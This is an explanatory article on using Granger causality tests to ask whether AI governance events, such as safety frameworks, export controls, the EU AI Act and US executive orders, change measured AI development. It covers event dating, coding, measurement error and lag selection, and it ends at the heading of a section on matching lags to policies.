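# Granger causality tests of whether AI governance events change AI development

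## What a Granger test asks, and why apply it to AI policy

A Granger causality test is a statistical test of whether past values of one series of measurements improve forecasts of another. The econometrician Clive Granger published the idea in 1969, and economists have used it on pairs such as money and national income, or advertising and consumer spending. In AI policy, one series would record governance events, which are dated acts meant to steer AI development, such as laws, executive orders, export controls and company safety frameworks. The other would be a development series, which tracks a measure of AI development such as the number of models released each month, the computing power used to train them, or their scores on a capability index.

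One example of an AI governance event is the publication of a safety framework, a document in which a developer describes how it will manage risks as its models grow more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts. Did frontier releases slow down after the frameworks came out?

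There is some reason to expect governance events to change AI development. OpenAI promised in its framework to halt development of any model that reached a "critical" level of capability until it had adequate safeguards, and Meta undertook not to release any model it rated "high" risk. But these promises only take effect when a model reaches the threshold. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one, and they released it with extra safeguards, which would have little effect on a monthly count of releases. The report calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies comply.

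### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wanted a definition of causality that data could contradict. Under his definition, X causes Y if the best possible forecast of Y using all the information in the universe up to now is better than the best forecast using all of that information except the history of X.

Nobody has all the information in the universe, and Granger conceded that this part of the definition was "completely unreal". His working version replaces the universe with a list of series that the analyst chooses. With only two series on the list, X causes Y if

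σ²(Y | past Y) > σ²(Y | past Y, past X)

where σ² is the variance of the forecast errors, roughly the average squared miss. The left side is the error variance of the best forecast from Y's own past. The right side is the error variance once the forecaster may also use the past of X.

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts each month's count of frontier releases from the counts in the previous six months. The errors have a variance of 4.0, so a typical forecast misses by two releases. Adding the number of safety frameworks that companies published in each of those six months lowers the variance to 3.6 and the typical miss to about 1.9 releases. If that improvement is real, frameworks Granger-cause releases. Both inputs are time series, meaning measurements of one thing at regular intervals. A lag is the number of periods between a past value and the value it helps to forecast, so this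 example uses lags of one to six months.

The inequality can hold whether AI development speeds up or slows down after governance events. For example, it would hold if bursts of frameworks regularly preceded and helped predict bursts of releases. Checking for a slowdown therefore requires looking at the sign and size of the estimated relationship as well as the test result.

Granger's definition of causality assumes that a cause comes before its effect. He wrote that the theory relies entirely on "the assumption that the future cannot cause the past". The definition also assumes that the cause contains information about the effect that is not in any other series under consideration.

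Both premises cause trouble in practice. The apparent timing depends on how often the series are measured. If frameworks affected releases one month later, but the analyst had figures only for every second month, the two series could seem to move at the same time. Whether a series has unique information depends on what else is on the list. Granger illustrated this with a hidden series that affects two others, one of them after a delay. Suppose that the pace of research inside AI companies drives frameworks in the same month and releases a month later. Frameworks would then help to forecast releases, even though no release date depended on a framework. Adding the pace of research to the list would remove the improvement, but outsiders can't measure that pace month by month.

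### From a definition to a test

The definition compares the best possible forecasts, but an analyst has only a limited stretch of data. Adding almost any series to a forecasting equation, even a column of coin tosses, reduces its errors in the months used to fit it. The analyst therefore can't interpret a drop in error from 4.0 to 3.6 without knowing how large a drop chance alone tends to produce.

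The null hypothesis is the assumption of no effect against which the analyst judges the data. In a Granger test, it is that past frameworks add nothing to the forecast of releases. The p-value is the probability of an improvement in the forecast at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if past frameworks added nothing, chance would produce such an improvement about three times in a hundred, not that there is a 97% chance that frameworks matter. In the usual version, the analyst fits two regressions, with and without past frameworks, and gets the p-value from an F-test comparing their fit.

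Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. A test with 20% power misses such an effect four times out of five, so a result of "no significant relationship" provides almost no information. Power may matter more than the p-value for AI governance, where the events are recent and few.

Granger also assumed that the series are stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. Release counts, training compute and capability scores have mostly risen, so the raw series do not meet this condition. Granger noted that without stationarity, causality could exist at one time and not at another. For example, governance frameworks could have constrained no developers in 2024 but some in 2026.

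Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argued for a stricter test than comparing fitted errors. In their view, the best evidence comes from forecasting periods that were not used to build the model, because a variable that fit the earlier data only by chance will not improve those forecasts. They applied this test to advertising and consumer spending in the United States. They could not show that advertising caused consumption, and found some evidence that consumption caused advertising. Similarly, AI governance could be a response to AI progress even where people assume it is influencing that progress.

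### Prediction and control

Granger wrote simply of "causality", but economists soon attached his name to the word because of a dispute about policy. In 1972 the economist Christopher Sims found that the money supply Granger-causes national income, which seemed to support the monetarist view that money drives the business cycle. According to Kevin Hoover in Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, the ensuing debate clarified that the concept concerns predictability, not control. Money could improve forecasts of income without giving the Federal Reserve an effective way to steer the economy. Econometricians therefore use the phrase "predictive causality" to warn readers that they don't mean causality in the everyday sense.

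The warning still stands in current econometrics. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, prefer the term "predictive relevance" and warn against interpreting it as the effect of a policy intervention. Inferring that effect requires further assumptions about what caused the policy changes, which the forecasting equation can't supply.

So there are three claims to keep apart in the case of the frameworks:

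- Companies published frameworks before releases slowed. A calendar is enough to check this.
- The record of frameworks improves forecasts of releases beyond what past releases provide. This is Granger causality, and a test can support it.
- Releases would have come faster if the companies had not published the frameworks. This concerns a world that nobody observed.

An event can help forecast model releases without affecting them. If companies tend to publish frameworks during long training runs that outsiders don't know about, a lull in releases will follow each framework, and past releases won't predict it. The framework is then a useful signal, but banning it would not bring the next model out any sooner. A test can also miss a real effect. If a framework delayed one model by three weeks, a test on noisy monthly counts could easily fail to detect it. The forecast is more useful to an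 investor than to a legislator deciding whether to make frameworks compulsory, who needs to know whether they change what companies do.

### The appeal for AI policy

The main reason to apply a Granger test to AI policy is that better methods are hard to find. Researchers can't run a randomized trial of global export controls, because there is no second world to use for comparison. Governments still have to decide what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": by acting early, policymakers may entrench measures that don't work, and by waiting for conclusive data they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A method that could provide some evidence from historical data alone is attractive in that position.

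The data are also unusually easy to get, because laws have dates and companies announce their frameworks and models publicly. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and fines for breaching them became possible in August 2026. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Those bills cover subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI, though, so they can't all be treated as comparable events.

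Granger opened his paper with the difficulty of deciding the direction of causality. In AI policy, rules may slow companies down, or companies' advances may prompt the rules. An analyst can test both directions on the same data. If each series helps to forecast the other, Granger called this feedback, which seems the most likely result in AI policy.

### Evidence on regulation and AI development

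The best evidence that regulation affects the timing of AI releases comes from studying releases individually. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in the UK. GovAI's researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason in each of 68 cases, and tentatively identified regulation as the main one in 56. Data protection law was the main obstacle. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its provisions on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, when fines were not yet possible.

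This is good evidence about where people could use a model, but weaker evidence about development, since the models had already been released in America. The attributions also depend on what companies disclose, and a company that holds back a product may find it convenient to blame the regulator. Delays became rarer over the period while AI rules multiplied, so a careless analyst could run a Granger test on the two series and conclude that regulation speeds up releases. GovAI offers more ordinary explanations for the decline, including that companies' compliance departments matured and that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

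Patents cover a longer period, but they reflect AI research in general rather than frontier models. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) covers applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-hungry ones, and AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen overall. Policies meant to promote AI can also have unwanted effects. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues used data on AI patents and government innovation policies in 42 countries. They report a temporary decline in the average quantity and quality of innovations, which they attribute to support for radical projects that take longer and fail more often. These findings are a reason not to assume that restrictions slow AI and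 subsidies speed it up.

There is much less evidence about the newer AI-specific rules. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for explicit references to the AI Act. They found just over 1,500 in more than four million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. The count is a poor measure of compliance, because developers can comply with a law without naming it. But their search ran to September 2026, a month after fines became possible, and they still write that little is known about how practitioners respond.

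Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reach a similar view of technology regulation more broadly. They describe the findings as mixed and causes as hard to establish, because economic and political shifts tend to accompany changes in regulation. In policy analysis, such shifts are the usual form of Granger's hidden series.

As of December 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web turn up no published Granger test that runs from governance events to frontier model releases or to measured capability. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) is a related event study that follows the copying of software projects on GitHub around four American policy dates. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) comes closer to a Granger test, with a model of how AI patenting and public response influence each other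 over time. The paper checks whether that relationship changed at four milestones in 2022: the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and the release of ChatGPT. For comparison, it repeats the analysis on the other eight months of the year as placebo dates, which show what chance produces when there is no milestone.

A placebo month, February, ranked first of the twelve months, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh. Only one of the four milestones was a governance event, and the outcomes were patents and public response, so the result is not direct evidence about whether frameworks slow releases. It is still a reason for caution about the method, because if an analysis of monthly data can't pick out ChatGPT's launch, one is unlikely to pick out the publication of a policy document.

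## Turning governance events and AI development into data

A Granger test needs two columns of numbers, with one row for each month or quarter. In AI policy, the analyst has to construct both. The analyst must decide what date and value to assign to a law, and what to measure as AI development. Reasonable analysts can make these choices differently and get different results from the same history.

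### Dating an event

A law has at least four dates: when its sponsors announce it, when a legislature or official adopts it, when it enters into force, and when an authority can start enforcing it. The table gives these dates for ten events that a study of frontier AI would probably include.

| Event | Announced | Adopted | In force | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports to China | 7 October 2022 | 7 October 2022 | In stages, 7–21 October 2022 | Same dates |
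| First company safety framework | September 2023 | September 2023 | September 2023 | Never (voluntary) |
| Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | 30 October 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 (duty to report) |
| Seoul safety commitments | May 2024 | May 2024 | Frameworks due February 2025 | Never (voluntary) |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | December 2023 (political deal) | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
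| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | July 2024 (party platform) | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | Not applicable |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 (bill) | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 (bill) | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 (Trump) | May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Framework due 1 August 2026 | Never (voluntary) |
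| Export directive on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |

Analysts have to choose which events to list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine approaches to frontier AI, also covers California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 never became law, but AI companies took it seriously enough to fight it. An analyst who thinks threatened rules affect AI development would add it to the list.

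The choice of event date hardly matters for the chip controls, but for the EU's duties on general-purpose models it can move the event by 32 months, from the political deal of December 2023 to the first possible fines in August 2026. If a test uses lags of one to six months, the early date means testing for an effect between January and June 2024, and the late date means testing between September 2026 and February 2027, a period that isn't over yet. The two tests would have no months in common, even though both would be described as measuring the effect of the AI Act.

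Even an executive order, which needs only one person's signature, can have several plausible dates. President Trump planned to sign Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026 but, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), rejected the draft hours beforehand. He signed a narrower version on 2 June. The main change, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, was that developers would be asked to submit models up to 30 days before public release instead of up to 90. A May date would therefore refer to a different policy from the one he signed. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review, which moves the start to August.

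*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners in June at the government's request, then opened them to the public on 9 July. If the order caused that delay, a test that dates the order to August would place the effect before the cause.

The best protection is to choose the date before looking at the outcome, based on how the law is expected to change behaviour. The enforcement date is right if fines change behaviour, while the adoption date is better if companies adjust as soon as they know the text. Trying all four dates and reporting the best result raises the risk of a false positive. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Tests on different dates for the same law are not fully independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but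 still well above 5%.

### Pulse, step and count

Once an event has a date, the analyst assigns a value to every month. Pulse coding uses 1 in the month of the event and 0 in all others. Step coding uses 1 from that month onwards and 0 before it. Count coding uses the running total of events.

Here is SB 53 coded in all three ways, dated by the governor's signature. The count covers state laws on frontier AI, so it rises again in December, when New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.

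| Coding | Jul 2025 | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan 2026 | Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each coding represents a different hypothesis about how events affect development. A pulse fits an event that disturbs development for only a few months. A step fits an event that changes development permanently. A count fits the hypothesis that each additional law has the same effect, so that New York's law matters exactly as much as California's.

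Pulse and step coding are suited to detecting different kinds of effect. Suppose companies release two frontier models a month, and a new rule delays one of them by a month. The monthly counts are then 2, 1, 3, 2, 2. Pulse coding with lags of one and two months can detect this as one fewer release followed by one extra. Step coding finds almost nothing, because it mainly compares the averages before and after the rule, and both are two. Now suppose the rule instead makes development harder, and releases fall permanently to 1.5 a month. Step coding fits this well, but pulse coding would attribute only the first two slow months to the rule and treat all later ones as normal.

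A permanent rule is often better coded as a pulse than as a step, because its effect on the monthly count of releases may be temporary. For example, if a rule permanently requires a 30-day review before each release, every model comes out about a month later than it otherwise would. The gap between releases stays the same, so the monthly count falls only in the first month.

The right coding also depends on whether the outcome is a level or a rate of change. If the outcome is the monthly change in a capability score, a single setback is a pulse and a lasting slowdown is a step. If the outcome is the score itself, a setback that companies never make up is a step, and a lasting slowdown is a gap that widens every month. Neither a pulse nor a step can describe a widening gap, so the analyst would need a column that counts the months since the event (0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). Analysts often convert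 their data from levels to changes to remove a trend, which turns a step into a pulse if they convert the event column too.

A count of governance events depends on what is treated as one event. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with safety frameworks by December 2025. Google DeepMind's was already in version 3.0 and Anthropic's in version 2.2, so counting revisions would give a much larger total. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at the summit and four joined later, which could be counted as one event, sixteen or twenty. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 should presumably lower the count, unless companies kept the practices they had adopted under it. A total that only rises also has a trend, which can make it seem related to any other rising series.

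Monthly data can't separate events in the same month, however they are coded. Executive Order 14409 and the export directive came ten days apart in June 2026, so their pulse columns are identical.

### Four measures of AI development

The main candidates for measuring AI development are counts of model releases, estimates of training compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, produces the compute estimates and the index. The release figures below are for the four companies in GovAI's study of delays in Europe.

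| Series | Start | Frequency | Trend | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | June 2018 | Exact dates, so any period | Upward; 3.9 a month on average to May 2026 | What counts as a release |
| Training compute | 1950 | One estimate per model | Four to five times a year since 2010, by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | Often a factor of several |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 2022 | One score per model | Growth almost twice as fast since April 2024 | A few points: Gemini 3 Pro at 154, range 151.5 to 158.4 |
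| METR's time horizon | 2019 | One estimate per tested model | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 (range 107 to 161) | Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, range 5.3 to 66 |

**Releases** were hard to count in June 2026. According to Coleman, Anthropic released Fable 5 shortly after Executive Order 14409, had to disable it after the export directive of 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. OpenAI previewed three GPT-5.6 models in June and opened them to everyone in July. An analyst who counts each model from its first preview finds four releases in June and none in July. Counting model families from the day the public can use them gives one in each month, or two in July if Fable 5's return counts.

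Release dates also lag behind development inside companies. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. A rule could therefore delay releases without slowing research.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. When a company publishes the size of its model and of its training data, outsiders can approximate it as

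operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. When the company publishes neither, they have to guess from its chips, its prices or the model's performance. Spending is easier to observe, now that Anthropic reports to investors. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But that is the bill for everything, including serving customers, and it could rise while the compute behind each new model fell.

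**The Epoch Capabilities Index** combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one score per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its usual form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the model should get half the marks. As the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to score a model on any subset of the benchmarks, so the index can span years in which the popular tests changed. The price is that every score depends on all the others, and adding a new benchmark can shift old results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster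 growth to April 2024, which an analyst has to allow for before crediting or blaming any policy of that year.

**The time horizon** is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It has the most intuitive unit of the four measures, but its error ranges are very wide for the longest horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks in METR's set, so few were left for measuring the upper limit of its ability.

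METR also revises its past estimates. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and tested 14 models again. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR changed the series again in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Analysts should use a single version of the data throughout, because joining old and new values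 without re-estimating them may create a break at the date of the revision.

Equal steps in the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in ability would make the horizon rise quickly through the easier range and more slowly afterwards, and an analyst could wrongly attribute the slowdown to a law that happened to be introduced when it began.

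### Records and monthly averages

To follow the frontier, analysts usually plot the best score so far:

record this month = the larger of last month's record and this month's best new score

A record can't fall, and it rises only when a better model comes out. In METR's January 2026 data, GPT-5 set a record of 214 minutes in August 2025. That record stood until 24 November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 320 minutes.

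Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, in the middle of the flat stretch. AI progress after the law is therefore zero at a lag of one month and jumps 50% at a lag of two months. Both results come from the dates on which two companies finished their models, not from the law. With only 14 re-tested models since 2023, most months have no new observation, so coincidences like this are hard to avoid.

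Filling the gaps by drawing a straight line between records, as some analysts would, is worse because it puts information from the future into the test's "past", and Granger's definition depends on keeping the two apart. The line gives October a value of about 285 minutes, which depends on a model that came out in November.

Monthly averaging damages the order of events in a less obvious way. The record stood at 214 minutes for the first 23 days of November and at 320 for the last seven, so the November average is

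(23 × 214 + 7 × 320) / 30 ≈ 239 minutes

If no better model had followed, the December average would have been 320. Averaging turns a jump on one day into a rise of 12% in November and another of 34% in December. A rule adopted on 28 November, four days after the release, would appear to come before most of the increase. Using the value on the last day of each month avoids this. Averaging also makes a series look more predictable than it is. The economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that even if daily changes are completely unpredictable, each change between monthly averages has a correlation of about 0.25 with the previous month's change.

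Shorter periods preserve the order of events better, but each contains fewer releases. GovAI's 375 releases average about 0.9 a week across four companies, so a weekly series would be mostly zeros and ones.

### Errors in the compute estimates

Until recently, nobody outside the companies could check the estimates of training compute for most leading models. Anthropic provided a partial check in December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and that public estimates had typically been too high.

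One estimator's revision suggests that the error could be about a factor of four, or roughly a year's growth on Epoch AI's trend. Vladimir Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based on some 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, he now guesses half as many chips, working in a number format that runs at half the speed, which implies about a quarter of the operations. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

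Whether such an error matters for a Granger test depends on how it changes over time. If every estimate were four times too high, growth rates would be unaffected and the test result would be the same. An error that grows is a bigger problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anyone who infers compute from model performance will mistake those improvements for extra compute and overestimate it by more each year. Corrections can distort the series too. If a database's maintainers lower its figures for 2026 but not for earlier years, compute will seem to stall in the year of Executive Order 14409 and the first possible fines under the AI Act.

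Random errors in the data can make a Granger test show an effect that doesn't exist, though people usually expect them only to hide real ones. Rough compute estimates, for example, only partly capture the pace of research. If companies publish frameworks when research is going well, the publication dates add information about that pace, and the test can come out positive even if no framework ever changed a training run.

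The error also matters for the events column because the rules use a compute threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish warns that this threshold alone could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. An analyst who enters a 1 for SB 53 may be testing its effect on a series that includes many models the definition excludes.

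Measures from inside the companies could eventually replace some of the guesswork. Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models back to 2023. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had done the same for its own models two weeks earlier. These series cover the months before and after most of the events in the table. They don't measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train it to solve problems and act as an assistant, so they wouldn't show the effect of a policy that changed only that stage.

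### When a rule changes what companies report

A disclosure rule can change the data without changing AI development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating more evidence about AI risks through company disclosures and incident reports. Suppose 20 serious incidents happen every quarter, and five of them become public before the law but 15 do afterwards. The recorded number triples, which could be misread as evidence that the law made AI more dangerous.

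Compute data can have the same problem. IT之家 notes that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Suppose developers release ten models a year, five trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations each and five with 0.5 × 10²⁶, and outsiders have figures only for the larger five. The recorded average is 3 × 10²⁶. If a new law then requires companies to report all ten, the recorded average falls by 42%, to 1.75 × 10²⁶, even though developers are training the same models as before.

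Testing placebo dates would not reveal the problem, because the jump occurs only at the real date. A longer series or a better choice of lag would not help either. The law does improve forecasts of the recorded average, so a finding of Granger causality would be correct for that average. The mistake would be to treat the recorded average as a measure of how much compute companies use.

It helps to follow only the models or companies with figures from both before and after the rule, which in the example are the five large models. Another option is to use an outcome that doesn't rely on company reports, such as the results of METR's own tests. But METR needs access to the models. It re-tested only 14 of its 33 models for the January 2026 update, partly because some of the older ones were no longer available to the public.

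## Running the test and choosing the lag

Once both columns exist, a computer can run the test in less than a second. Choosing how many past months to include is harder, because the result can depend on that number.

### Two regressions and an F-test

Let Y be the monthly change in a capability index, and X the number of safety frameworks that companies published in the month. With three lags, the restricted regression (without frameworks) is

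Yₜ = a + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + b₃Yₜ₋₃ + error

and the unrestricted regression (with frameworks) is

Yₜ = a + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + b₃Yₜ₋₃ + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂ + c₃Xₜ₋₃ + error

The computer picks the coefficients (a, b and c) that make the residual sum of squares as small as possible. This is the total of the squared misses, or RSS for short. Under the null hypothesis, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all zero. The F-statistic compares the two fits:

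F = [(RSS restricted − RSS unrestricted) / p] / [RSS unrestricted / (n − 2p − 1)]

Here p is the number of lags and n is the number of months in the regressions. The numerator is the reduction in squared error per added coefficient. The denominator is the remaining squared error per degree of freedom (observations minus coefficients). If past frameworks have no predictive value, the two are about equal on average and F is usually near 1.

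In an invented example, the analyst has 60 months of data. The first three months lack a full set of lags, which leaves 57. The RSS is 12.0 without frameworks and 10.8 with them. The unrestricted regression has seven coefficients and therefore 50 degrees of freedom:

F = (1.2 / 3) / (10.8 / 50) = 0.4 / 0.216 ≈ 1.85

For a test at the 5% level, F has to exceed 2.79, according to *Upper Critical Values of the F Distribution*, a table from NIST, the US standards agency. A value of 1.85 is well below that, with a p-value of about 0.15. Adding frameworks cuts the squared error by 10%, but adding three columns of random numbers would cut it by about 6% on average, and a significant result would require a cut of about 14%.

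For the reverse test, the analyst swaps the columns and checks whether past changes in the index improve forecasts of the number of frameworks. The two unrestricted regressions form a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations in which each series depends on past values of itself and of the others. *grangersearch* (Korfiatis, 2026) introduces software that runs the test in both directions and gives an example from Canadian data for 1980 to 2000. Past employment improved forecasts of unemployment (p < 0.0001), but past unemployment did not significantly improve forecasts of employment (p = 0.30).

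The reverse test is less reliable for governance events than for employment. The F-statistic only approximately follows its textbook distribution, and the approximation improves as the sample grows. A good approximation requires more data when the series being forecast is mostly zeros, as an events column usually is.

Neither direction of the test covers effects within the same month. If a company publishes a framework on the day it releases a model, both columns change in the same month, and the test can't show which led to the other.

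### The cost of each lag

Each additional lag uses up one month of data and adds two coefficients. The table shows the effect on a series of 60 months. The second-to-last column gives the average percentage by which past frameworks would reduce the RSS if they had no predictive value. The last column gives the smallest percentage reduction that would be statistically significant.

| Lags | Months used | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | Average cut if useless | Cut needed at the 5% level |
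|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 3 | 56 | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 57 | 7 | 50 | 6% | 14% |
| 6 | 54 | 13 | 41 | 13% | 25% |
| 12 | 48 | 25 | 23 | 34% | 53% |

With 12 lags, the test estimates 25 coefficients from 48 observations. Even an unrelated series would then explain, on average, a third of the variation that past progress leaves unexplained, and frameworks would have to explain more than half of it to be significant. It seems unlikely that any policy document has such a large effect on monthly progress.

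Adding a third series, such as investment in AI, makes this worse because each equation would then have 37 coefficients at 12 lags. Chen and Wang point out that the number of lag coefficients in the whole system grows with the square of the number of series, so it rises from 48 with two series to 108 with three. This is a problem because the obvious way to account for a hidden common cause is to add it to the regression.

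Using too few lags can make the test positive when there is no effect. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and updates its safety framework three months after each release, and the updates don't affect the release schedule. Each update still comes three months before the next model. With three monthly lags, the restricted regression leaves out the release from six months earlier, so past updates greatly improve the forecast and the test is positive. With six lags, past releases predict the next one perfectly and the updates add nothing.

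### AIC and BIC

Analysts usually choose the number of lags with an information criterion, a score that weighs how well the equations fit against how many coefficients they have. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The analyst calculates the score for each number of lags and takes the lowest. Korfiatis gives the formulas for a VAR as

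AIC(p) = log|Σₚ| + 2pK² / T

BIC(p) = log|Σₚ| + pK² log(T) / T

where K is the number of series and T the number of observations. Σₚ is the covariance matrix of the errors with p lags, and its determinant |Σₚ| is a single number that shrinks as the equations fit better. The second term is a penalty for extra coefficients. The only difference between the formulas is that AIC has a 2 where BIC has log(T), so BIC has the heavier penalty whenever there are at least eight observations.

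AIC and BIC can select different lags because BIC penalises extra lags more heavily. Suppose the analyst has two series of 60 months and considers up to 12 lags. Every version should use the same 48 months so that the scores are comparable. Each extra lag then raises the penalty by 8/48, or about 0.17, under AIC and by about 0.32 under BIC. An extra lag therefore improves the score only if it shrinks |Σₚ| by more than about 15% under AIC or 28% under BIC. If a fourth lag shrinks it by 20%, four lags score better than three under AIC but worse under BIC.

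There is evidence against relying on information criteria to choose the lag. In *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, Bruns and Stern (2019) simulated the whole testing process. When the degrees of freedom were small to moderate, information criteria tended to select too many lags, and regressions with too many lags tended to produce false positives. One reason is that the analyst uses the same data to choose the lags and to test X. A chance match between Y and the distant past of X makes an extra lag look worthwhile, and then makes X look significant. The F-test doesn't allow for this, because it treats the number of lags as if the analyst had fixed it in advance.

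BIC tends to give fewer lags, and it can easily give too few. In one simulation in *Graphical identification of structural vector autoregressions through lag exclusions* (2026), the third lag had a weak effect on only some of the series. BIC left it out in every run, even with 500 observations, and the number of wrong links between series nearly tripled. The paper concludes that too few lags do far more damage than slightly too many, though it judged this by the whole network of links, not by the false-positive rate of a single test. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025) reports that BIC finds the right number of lags given enough data, but performed poorly in small samples when the simulated system had ten series.

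In *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues simulated pairs of series in which X affected Y after a delay of 7 to 21 periods. Even with 1,000 observations and little noise, BIC's lag count was off by almost 11 on average, and it was nearly always too low. AIC's was off by less than half a lag, but with more noise it was off by almost 10.

An analyst of AI policy should expect long delays and noisy data, with perhaps 60 observations instead of 1,000. Reporting the test at several reasonable lags is safer than trusting one criterion. Korfiatis recommends this and finds that Canadian employment predicts unemployment at every lag from one to eight quarters. If the result for safety frameworks appeared with five lags but not with four or six, chance would be the more likely explanation.

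### Matching the lag to the policy

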